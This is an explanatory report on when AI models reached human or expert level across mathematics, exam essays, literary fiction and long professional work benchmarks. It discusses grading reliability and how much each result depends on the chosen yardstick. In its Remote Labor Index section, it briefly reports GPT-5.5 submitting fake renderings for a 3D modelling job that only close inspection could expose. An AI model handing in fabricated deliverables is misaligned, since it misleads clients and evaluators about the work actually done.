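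Unusually, the release includes a failure rate. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major problems, and the model made progress on roughly 9% and fully solved about 6%. No mathematician had solved any of these problems, so 6% does not indicate poor performance as it would on an exam. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated to cost between $100 and $1,000.

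The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line in the complex plane. If so, the number of primes below any given number stays very close to a known approximation.

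Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. His attempt to turn it into a readable paper passed 250,000 pages, and he called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Alberto Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Nobody needs to read those pages to know that the theorem is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, sets out four checks:

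- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in his code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted every step. For two of them there is a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

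Checking took about a day. In the 2025 mathematics olympiad, by contrast, experts had to read and judge each proof. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, much as it can test a contest program, except that a program can pass all of its tests and still be wrong.

The Riemann proof is harder to interpret as a measure of a model's ability than an exam score, because a professional mathematician was involved throughout. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge described steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Williams (2026) reports other successes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*: OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about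 the flow of fluids, in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

By December 2026, AI systems and people who relied heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. djbinder describes the best systems as superhuman at finding solutions to such problems. It is hard to say how much of that ability belongs to the systems alone when a mathematician steered the work, as Alpöge did.

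Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. This suggests that the models weren't mainly searching for counterexamples, even though a single one can refute a general claim and is often easy to check.

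## English essays and literary writing

GPT-4 came within a point of full marks on the verbal section of the GRE. On the writing section of the same test it did about as well as the median test-taker, and no better than GPT-3.5. On the two AP exams in English, both models got a 2 out of 5. These are some of the results that OpenAI published in March 2023, with percentiles in brackets:

| Exam | Format | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
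|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | Multiple choice | 154 of 170 (63) | 169 of 170 (99) |
| GRE Writing | Two essays | 4 of 6 (54) | 4 of 6 (54) |
| AP English Language | Both | 2 (14–44) | 2 (14–44) |
| AP English Literature | Both | 2 (8–22) | 2 (8–22) |
| AP World History | Both | 4 (65–87) | 4 (65–87) |
| AP US History | Both | 4 (74–89) | 5 (89–100) |

According to the percentile ranges, 8% of students got a 1 in English Literature and another 14% got a 2, so 78% scored higher than GPT-4. In English Language, 56% did.

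A 2 on either English exam reflects both the essays and a multiple-choice section. The essays count for about 55% of the English Language score, according to EssayGrader's *AP English Language & Composition Rubric Overview*. GRE Writing is the only score in the table that depends entirely on essays, and both models reached the median on it.

### What the essays ask for

Students taking the AP English Literature exam write three essays: one on a poem, one on a passage of fiction, and one that argues for an interpretation of a longer work. College Board's *AP English Literature Scoring Rubrics* (2019) allots each essay up to 6 points: 1 for a thesis, up to 4 for evidence and commentary, and 1 for sophistication.

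In 2019, students had to analyse how P. K. Page's techniques in the poem "The Landlady" convey a complex portrayal of the landlady, according to College Board's *AP English Literature and Composition 2020 Free-Response Scoring Guidelines* (2019). A thesis that only restates the question, such as "Page uses literary techniques to give a complex portrayal", earns no point. A thesis such as "Page makes the landlady's prying look like loneliness" would probably earn it. College Board's *AP English Literature and Composition 2025 Scoring Guidelines* (2025) requires only that the poem contain at least minimal evidence that could support the claim.

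The thesis point is therefore fairly easy to get. The four points for evidence and commentary are harder, because the student has to choose details from the poem and explain how they support the interpretation. An essay that only lists metaphors would earn few of these points.

In AP English Language, students write an argument that draws on supplied sources, an analysis of someone else's rhetoric, and an argument of their own. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, GRE candidates wrote one essay giving a view on an issue and another analysing an argument, as *Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT, GPT-4, and Microsoft Bing Chatbots for GRE Test* (2023) describes. ETS, which runs the GRE, dropped the argument-analysis essay in September 2023.

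GPT-4 earned 95% of the marks on the written part of AP US History, which also includes essays. A history essay needs a thesis too, but it earns credit for relevant facts that the question doesn't supply, and a model can learn many of these in pretraining. GPT-4 could evidently organise an argument in formal prose when the content was mostly factual.

Art History fits this explanation less well, because GPT-4 got full marks on the written part even though some of the questions call for interpretation. But the course has a fixed list of works, and nearly all of them have been written about extensively, while the poem in an English exam may have very little published commentary.

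### How OpenAI marked them

OpenAI based its essay scores on very little grading, since one or two contractors read a single answer to each question. It did not report whether the graders knew that a model had written the essays, or how often two graders agreed. The answers came from a version of GPT-4 dated 23 February 2023, which wasn't the final version.

Official marking is more thorough. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) used 1,581 written answers from the GRE and two other testing programs. Thoroughly trained raters and e-rater, an automated scoring engine, had already scored all of them.

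A grading error of one grade would have changed GPT-4's percentile considerably. A 3 in English Language would have put it above the 44th percentile, possibly level with the median student, and a 3 in Literature would have put it above the 22nd.

Erratic marking still doesn't explain the pattern well. Two models each took two exams, each with three essays, and all four grades were 2s. Random errors would have raised some grades and lowered others. Consistently harsh marking of English essays is possible but would be odd, because graders recruited in the same way were so generous with GPT-4's history and art history answers.

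The prompt is another possible cause, because its sample essay came from the GRE. GRE essays are arguments about general issues, so the sample is a poor guide to analysing a poem line by line. However, OpenAI also used it for writing about American history, where it is no better a guide.

### Knowing about literature

The lag disappears when an exam tests the humanities with multiple-choice questions. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 questions from five Brazilian university entrance exams, including the ENEM, the national exam, which more than 4 million students took in 2024.

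On the ENEM 2024 questions, o3 scored 100% in the languages section. All 20 models beat the average student in languages, human sciences (history, geography, sociology and philosophy) and natural sciences. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 Nano, scored below the average student in mathematics. Across the five exams, the models averaged 93.9% in human sciences and 62.7% in mathematics.

A question from FUVEST, the entrance exam for the University of São Paulo, asks which of several lists of characteristics is entirely correct for *Heart, Head and Stomach*, a novel by the 19th-century Portuguese writer Camilo Castelo Branco. One list includes the parody of romantic life, and another the caricature of romantic values. A model can answer this kind of question if it has learned what critics say about the book, without interpreting it or finding passages that support an interpretation.

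Godoy's results support the claim that models can recognise a correct statement about either Shakespeare or the Brazilian novelist Machado de Assis. They don't support Godoy's broader conclusion that models comprehend Machado as readily as Shakespeare.

The comparison with students also has limits. Godoy left out questions that depend on pictures, and the benchmark doesn't cover the ENEM's compulsory essay. Godoy also warns that the exams are public, so models may have trained on some of the questions. The average ENEM candidate is a school leaver, not someone who has chosen to study literature.

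GPT-4's GRE results show the same pattern. It scored at the 99th percentile on the multiple-choice verbal section and at the 54th on the writing section. This comparison has fewer complications because both sections belong to one test and nearly the same people take them.

### Essays that examiners marked blind

University examiners graded GPT-4 more favorably than OpenAI's graders had. Researchers at the University of Reading used it to answer exam questions for several undergraduate psychology modules and submitted the answers under fake student identities. The markers failed to detect 94% of the papers and gave them higher grades than real students' work, according to IET's *Exam markers unable to detect AI answers in university papers*.

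One of the main doubts about GPT-4's bar exam essays is that the graders knew a model had written them. The Reading markers didn't know, and they marked the answers as part of their ordinary job, by the same standards as everyone else's. However, psychology answers depend heavily on knowing the research, so this result resembles the one in AP US History and provides little evidence about literary analysis.

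Findings for school essays are similar. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) cites work by Herbold and colleagues in which essays written by AI models earned grades comparable to or higher than students'. It cautions against treating such scores as a direct comparison of ability. That seems right, because school rubrics give marks for correct grammar and clear structure, which models produce easily, so an essay with an ordinary argument can still get a good mark.

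The first reasoning models apparently did little to improve essay writing. In September 2024, Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* found o1 much better than other leading models at puzzles but not noticeably better at reasoning about language. OpenAI reported that people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

Law professors later gave o3 much higher grades than GPT-4-turbo had earned, so the models' essays improved in at least one subject. Examiners don't seem to have blindly marked literature essays by GPT-5 or a later model in any published test. That is surprising, because two of GPT-4's most conspicuous failures were in this subject.

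### Fiction by trained writers and by models

There is a better experiment on literary fiction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs, which grant the highest degree in creative writing in the United States. These writers are an expert baseline in the strict sense.

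The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. A prompt specified the content in detail. The models took part in two ways:

- GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, along with examples of the author's prose.
- For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means that they trained it further, on the author's complete works. Each author got a separate model.

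Readers then saw pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without being told which was which. For each pair, they chose which excerpt was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The readers were 28 people with MFA training, including the writers (nobody judged their own work), and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

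The paper reports its main results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. Suppose readers choose the model's excerpt in a share p of the pairs. The odds of choosing it are p / (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the person's excerpt are (1 − p) / p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

When judging quality, MFA-trained readers chose the human excerpt over the prompted model's about 73% of the time, or less than three times as often as they chose the model's. This figure comes from the odds ratio of 0.13 for their choices. The square root of that ratio, 0.36, is the odds that a reader chose the model's excerpt. Chakrabarty and colleagues instead describe the ratio as a preference of about eight to one for human writing. The square-root formula also reproduces the win rates that their paper gives for the fine-tuned models.

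| How often readers chose the model's excerpt | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers, style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained readers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

When the models were only prompted, MFA-trained readers clearly preferred the human writing, while general readers slightly preferred the models' writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' writing.

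The 58% figure is the most important for a claim of human level, but also the least certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63%, so MFA-trained readers may have only very slightly preferred the fine-tuned models' prose. Their preference on style was much clearer, which isn't surprising, since each model had been trained on all of an author's published work. When the researchers combined both groups' votes on quality, the model won significantly more often than the human writers for 21 of the 30 authors. The amount of text available for an author made almost no difference.

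The human writers were also at a disadvantage, because a novelist with an MFA has spent years developing a voice and this task required using someone else's. The study doesn't show how the fine-tuned models would have done against the same people writing in their own voices.

### Bad writing, flat style or unreliable judges

Readers disagree about prose far more than markers disagree about mathematics, so the lag could have been mostly noise. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the quality of prompted models' excerpts, kappa was 0.41 among MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. If both options are equally popular, two MFA-trained readers would agree on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on about 54%, compared with 50% by chance.

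Noise of this kind pushes a win rate towards 50%, so it can't explain why MFA-trained readers chose the prompted models only 27% of the time. It also doesn't fully explain why the other group preferred the models, because a few hundred readers with a weak shared preference can still produce a reliable average. The two groups seem to have different tastes.

If the people who rank chatbot replies during RLHF share the tastes of the general readers, the training will reward prose that experienced writers dislike. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, called ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat", which is roughly what one would expect from training on such rankings.

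There is good evidence that a recognisable style was part of the problem. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned models' and none of the human-written ones. Among prompted excerpts, MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose those with higher detection scores, while general readers' choices hardly varied with the score.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal after fine-tuning to the loss of such quirks, especially clichés. But in their own analysis, clichés and the other features they measured accounted for only 16.4% of the link between detection scores and MFA-trained readers' choices, so something else about the prose must account for most of it.

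Fine-tuning shows that ChatGPT could write better than its usual prose suggested. But training on an author's books both removes a bad habit and teaches new skills, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. Comparing a model's fiction before and after RLHF would help to separate the two, but OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF only on multiple-choice questions.

Flat style is a weaker explanation for GPT-4's poor AP English results. Only one of the essay rubric's six points is for sophistication, and a dull essay that explains its evidence well can earn the other five. GPT-4 probably also lost marks on the commentary or the multiple-choice questions. It therefore seems to have been weak at literary analysis in 2023, while flat style was a bigger handicap in fiction.

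### Can models mark the essays?

Recent results are scarce partly because human marking is slow. The CFA studies used models to mark written answers instead, but this method works less well for essays.

In 2026, a team led by the University of Cambridge had three leading AI systems mark more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The systems' degree classifications (a first, a 2:1 and so on) matched the human examiners' between 35% and 65% of the time. The systems often misjudged the best and worst essays. This is a serious fault when testing whether a model writes as well as the top performers, because the test requires telling excellent essays from good ones.

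*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement between machine and human markers depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. A marking system that does well at one university may do badly at another. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) reports research from Cardiff and Melbourne that found AI inadequate for grading essays and unable to replace human markers.

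The validity of AI marking probably depends on the type of question. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human marking of structured questions, essays and scientific plots. They concluded that AI marks are valid to the extent that a marker can tie them to explicit criteria. A CFA answer comes with a list of points to award, whereas a marker of literary essays has to decide whether an interpretation is convincing.

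An AI grader that disagrees with human examiners this often can't establish that a model has reached their standard. These studies don't prove that the human marks were correct, though, and when two examiners give the same work different grades, an AI grader can't match both.

### Which human standard have models reached?

When models reached human level in writing depends on the comparison group and the kind of writing. GPT-3.5 scored at the median on GRE Writing in OpenAI's tests, so by that standard writing hardly lagged behind other exams. GPT-4 beat undergraduates on psychology exams but scored below the median student in AP English. Newer models have probably passed that median on the essays, given how much they have improved on other written exams, but this is unproven.

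In short fiction, MFA-trained readers judged the prompted models of 2024 to be below the expert baseline, while general readers judged them level with it or slightly above. Both groups judged fine-tuned models to be above it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so the result for prompting may well be out of date.

The study did not compare any model with a top author, because the human excerpts were imitations of Han Kang or Rushdie rather than those authors' own work. The excerpts were also very short. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models could not control plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without human help. They put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81 per author, about 0.3% of what their writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. That figure excludes the human work of turning the raw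 output into a publishable novel.

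## Long work assignments

The bar exam and the informatics olympiad each take two days, but many professional projects take longer. Professionals also hand in work such as a set of drawings, a video or a company's month-end accounts, rather than exam answers, and they usually start from files someone else supplied. Since 2024, researchers have built tests out of this kind of work. The model runs as an agent, using a program called a harness to open files, run commands and click on the screen, one step after another, until the model ends the run.

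### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval is still fairly close to an exam, because each request contains all the information needed and the model answers once. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience took the tasks from their own jobs and supplied the finished work. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

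For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with the experts rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. Because this score counts ties in the model's favour, parity is somewhat above 50%. If a tenth of the comparisons are ties, for example, a model that wins as often as it loses scores 55%.

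The grading is also noisy. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and some graders could probably recognise a model by its style (Grok 4 occasionally referred to itself as Grok). Still, win rates in the paper's cost analysis rose with newer models, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. These scores are all from 2025, and the models of late 2026 would very likely do better.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses longer and messier jobs. Its 240 projects, together worth about $144,000, include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Most were bought from freelancers who had already done the work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 hours. Three evaluators compared each agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and voted on whether a reasonable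 client would accept it as the commissioned work.

The best agent in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. GPT-5 completed 1.7%, although it had won 39.0% of its comparisons on GDPval. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but that isn't strong evidence of careful judging, because two people who each accepted 2.5% of the deliverables at random would agree 95% of the time.

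The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher scores in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, according to The Decoder. Part of the rise came from a better harness and larger budgets. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article about the update, explains that a second agent now inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's run after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the remaining 22.

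Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried automated judges. The judges overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by a factor of about two and a half. On one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and examining its geometry.

### Computer tasks marked by code

Other tests use tasks whose results a program can check, so they don't need human judges. *OSWorld* (2024) has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. Computer science students who had never used the programs completed 72.36% of them. That is a weak reference point for a professional standard, since someone who uses the software every day would presumably do better. Agents went from about 12% to 66.3%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which left them about six points behind the students at the end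 of 2025. Newer models have probably closed that gap.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, is much harder. It was published in June 2026 with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks, such as laying out a circuit board. The agent works on a virtual machine with the input files and the software, but cannot see the expert's reference files.

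Code marks nearly all of the work. It often checks a basic requirement before awarding any marks for quality. For example, a machining plan scores zero if the cutting tool would collide with something on its path, however accurate the rest of the plan is. A model judges some visual results, but only by answering narrow yes-or-no questions. Sun and colleagues sent a task back for redesign if the only proposed way to mark it was to ask a model whether the result looked right. The benchmark therefore leaves out work that is hard to check, which matters for the verifiability explanation.

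In June, the best combination was GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

| Tier | Tasks | Fully completed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| Overall | 152 | 24.0% | |

(The tiers overlap slightly.) On the hardest tier, no combination managed more than 2.6%, which is one task out of 38.

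The scores have risen quickly since then. Snorkel AI's current leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 45.9% of tasks fully completed. However, its 122 tasks seem somewhat easier than the 147 on the archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 38.2% of tasks on the archived version and 43.4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra completed 34.2% and 42.6%. The change of tasks therefore adds about five to eight points, and the real gain since June is closer to 14 points than to 22. The current leaderboard doesn't separate the tiers, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came on the hardest tasks.

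Neither the June results nor the leaderboard includes a human score. The experts' finished projects prove that the tasks are possible, but another expert given the same written instructions might well fail some of them. The 45.9% pass rate therefore doesn't measure how close agents are to human level.

OSWorld 2.0, a sequel with 108 long workflows, has the same limitation. Snorkel AI reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5, scores 44.33% when allowed up to 500 steps, but gives no human score for comparison.

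### The accountants who averaged 37%

One recent study that includes people, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), reported on 1 October that frontier models now have perfect scores on accounting tasks where the average accountant scores about 37%. Barton works for Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tasks to AI developers.

Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. They carried out four month-end closes, in which they had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Their scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Among the older models Barton tested, GPT-4o scored close to zero, o3 was already above the accountants'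 average, and GPT-5 scored about 69%.

The human score is low partly because of how Mercor made the tasks. The task writers originally set out to defeat models, so they added requirements that are easy to miss and that affect later figures. Overlooking one number could make most of the table wrong. The writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%, so the participants did about as well as predicted. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company, which a working accountant would normally have.

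The exact average is uncertain because the test covered only 12 people and four tasks, but Opus 5 beat even the best participant, so it has passed this expert baseline on short, well-specified bookkeeping. A second company, the accounting software seller Digits, reported that five general models beat its human baseline by a smaller margin on a simpler job, sorting 2,000 transactions into categories.

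Barton's study used simplified versions of tasks from a longer benchmark, on which models are far from perfect. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 had the top score in July, meeting 56.4% of the marking criteria. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now lists a top score of 71.5% on a smaller set of 100 tasks. In those tasks, the agent gets a short request with no list of files or suggested method. The best models meet most of the criteria but get everything right on the first try in only a small share of tasks.

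### Why passing the exam isn't enough

A model that answers each of 100 exam questions correctly with 99% probability will score about 99 and easily pass. Suppose instead that a project has 100 steps, that each has a 99% chance of going right, and that any mistake spoils the result. The chance of finishing without a mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The same level of skill earns a distinction on the exam and fails nearly two projects out of three. Small differences in accuracy, which would hardly affect an exam result, matter enormously over many steps:

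| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Errors do less damage in real projects, because a worker can notice and fix them. If an agent with 99% accuracy catches nine out of ten of its errors in time, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This is probably one reason why adding a second agent to inspect the work helped on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues had traced many of the 2025 failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game.

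The calculation predicts that longer jobs are harder, but the evidence is mixed. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, how long the freelancer took did not predict whether an agent would succeed. Length and difficulty are also hard to separate in these results. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out that few agent benchmarks vary task length in a controlled way.

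In Agents' Last Exam, agents seem to fail more from a lack of specialised knowledge than from mistakes in execution. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agent often wrote an improvised script where a professional would have used dedicated software. Models that do well on knowledge exams can still lack this kind of knowledge because exams mostly cover what textbooks explain, and how an engineer sets up a particular simulation program may hardly appear in writing.

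Models also do worse when context is missing. Exam questions include the relevant facts, but clients' requests often leave some out. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what the task required. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents regular tasks from their research organisation, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather the context themselves, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 65% of the marks.

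When Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the failures on the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% of the deliverables had corrupt or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes. In other projects, the house looked different from one picture to the next. GPT-5 lost comparisons on GDPval mostly because of formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares until OpenAI told it to convert its pages to images and check them. That instruction was part of a longer prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points, so some of its failures in 2025 were easy to fix.

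Even a capable agent can be unreliable. DualEntry, another accounting software company, reports that xAI's Grok 4.7 was right 88.1% of the time but passed only 74.3% of the tasks in all three runs. If every task had the same chance of success and the runs were independent, the second figure would be 68% (0.881³). If the model always failed the same tasks, it would be 88%. The actual result lies in between, so some errors are consistent weaknesses and others are random. Random errors are a problem for employers because an agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time.

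Somebody therefore has to check the work, which takes up much of the time that the model saves. In GDPval, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes for a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. If the professional redoes every task that GPT-5 doesn't win, the average time is

4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way saved only 11% of the time. With GPT-4o, the same procedure would have taken longer than doing the work without a model.

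### Which professions are ahead

In Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 had similar strengths. With partial credit, they averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that models get much more practice with tools in fields close to programming. As with the Spanish health exams, though, the order of the fields may partly reflect how difficult their tasks are, which can't be corrected for without human scores. Some fields also have very few tasks, with only two each in law and education in version 1.1.

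Other tests fill in part of the picture. The percentages for work below come from different benchmarks, so they are only a rough guide to the order:

| Profession | Exams and contests | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Weak in 2023, elite by 2025 | 64.8% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench |
| Accounting | 97.1% on the first stage of Japan's 2026 exam | 100% on short closes, 71.5% of criteria on long ones |
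| Law | Passed the bar exam in 2023 | 46.0% of tasks on SnorkelLegal |
| Finance | Passed all three CFA levels by 2025 | 25.1% of tasks on SnorkelFinance 2.0 |

The figures for programming, law and finance are the best scores on Snorkel AI's site in late 2026. In a study by the evaluation company Vals AI, every AI tool beat the average lawyer at writing legal research reports, even though the lawyers could use digital search tools (Fortune, 2025).

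Programming's place in the order has changed the most. It was one of the last subjects in which models reached human level on exams and contests, years after law, but it is near the front in long assignments. An agent can run a program to see whether it works, and most of its tools are themselves programs. However, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, covered by Fortune (2026), found below-average success rates in both legal and IT jobs. It also found that models had at most a 50% chance of producing work of "superior" quality at any task length.

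In GDPval, the best models came closest to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, sectors that have no well-known professional exam to compare with. The exam results also don't cover design and architecture, which are among the hardest kinds of work for agents. On the Remote Labor Index in 2025, the few successes were mostly audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and interactive charts. Medicine has plenty of exam scores, but the tests of long assignments include little of what doctors do. For example, one of the health tasks in Agents' Last Exam is a survival analysis of lung cancer data, which a statistician could do.

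Results can differ just as much within a profession. The accountants scored 37% and the models 100% on finding and adding up numbers under precise instructions. On MBABench 2.0, where agents have to build a whole financial model in a spreadsheet, the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 15.8% of the tasks. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) judged all the tasks in GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark to be relatively self-contained. They think even a perfect score would not mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

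## The order in full, and how far it depends on the yardstick

Each cell in the table below gives the earliest general model known to have reached the standard, with the date of its release or first published result. An asterisk marks weak evidence. A dash means none of the studies covered so far makes the comparison, so a newer model may well have reached the standard. The table excludes systems built for one kind of contest, such as AlphaCode.

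| Exam or benchmark | Format | Pass mark | Median test-taker | Expert or top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Art History, AP Psychology | Multiple choice and written | none | GPT-3.5 (Nov 2022) | GPT-3.5 (Nov 2022)* |
| GRE Verbal | Multiple choice | none | GPT-3.5 (Nov 2022) | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) |
| GRE Writing | Essays | none | GPT-3.5 (Nov 2022)* | – |
| Medical licensing exams | Multiple choice | ChatGPT (Nov 2022)* | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | o1-preview (Sep 2024)*, GPT-5.2 (late 2025) |
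| LSAT | Multiple choice | none | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | o1 (Sep 2024)* |
| Uniform Bar Exam | Multiple choice, essays, practical tasks | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* | – |
| CFA Level I | Multiple choice | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | – | – |
| CFA Level II | Multiple choice on cases | GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* | – | – |
| CFA Level III | Multiple choice and written | GPT-4o (2024)* | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | none | – | o1 (Sep 2024)* |
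| AIME | Short answers | none | o1 (Sep 2024)* | o1 (Sep 2024)* |
| Codeforces | Programs | none | o1-preview (Sep 2024) | o3 (Feb 2025) |
| Law school finals | Written answers | – | o3 (2025) | o3 (2025)* |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Proofs | none | OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models (Jul 2025) | Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's models (Jul 2026)* |
| Month-end accounts | Finished work | none | – | o3 (2025)* beat the average accountant, Claude Opus 5 (2026)* the best of 12 |
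| Remote Labor Index | Finished work | none | – | Not reached by July 2026 |
| AP English exams | Multiple choice and essays | none | Not reached by GPT-4 | – |

GPT-4's bar exam result has an asterisk because *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* places it only slightly above the median first-time taker, and that lead depends on disputed essay marks.

Even the record of which models passed CFA Level II is inconsistent. For the 2023 study, Patel and colleagues list GPT-4 as passing in their results table but as failing in their introduction. In their own runs, a version from June 2023 passed only when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4o's narrow pass on Level III is just as uncertain, because its written score had a standard deviation of 5.6 points when it answered directly.

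The LSAT entry is probably safe, although OpenAI reported only that o1 got more than 95% of the questions right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* has since documented a model answering every question correctly. Removing the thinking phase before answering lowered the best models' scores by up to 8 percentage points, mostly in logical reasoning.

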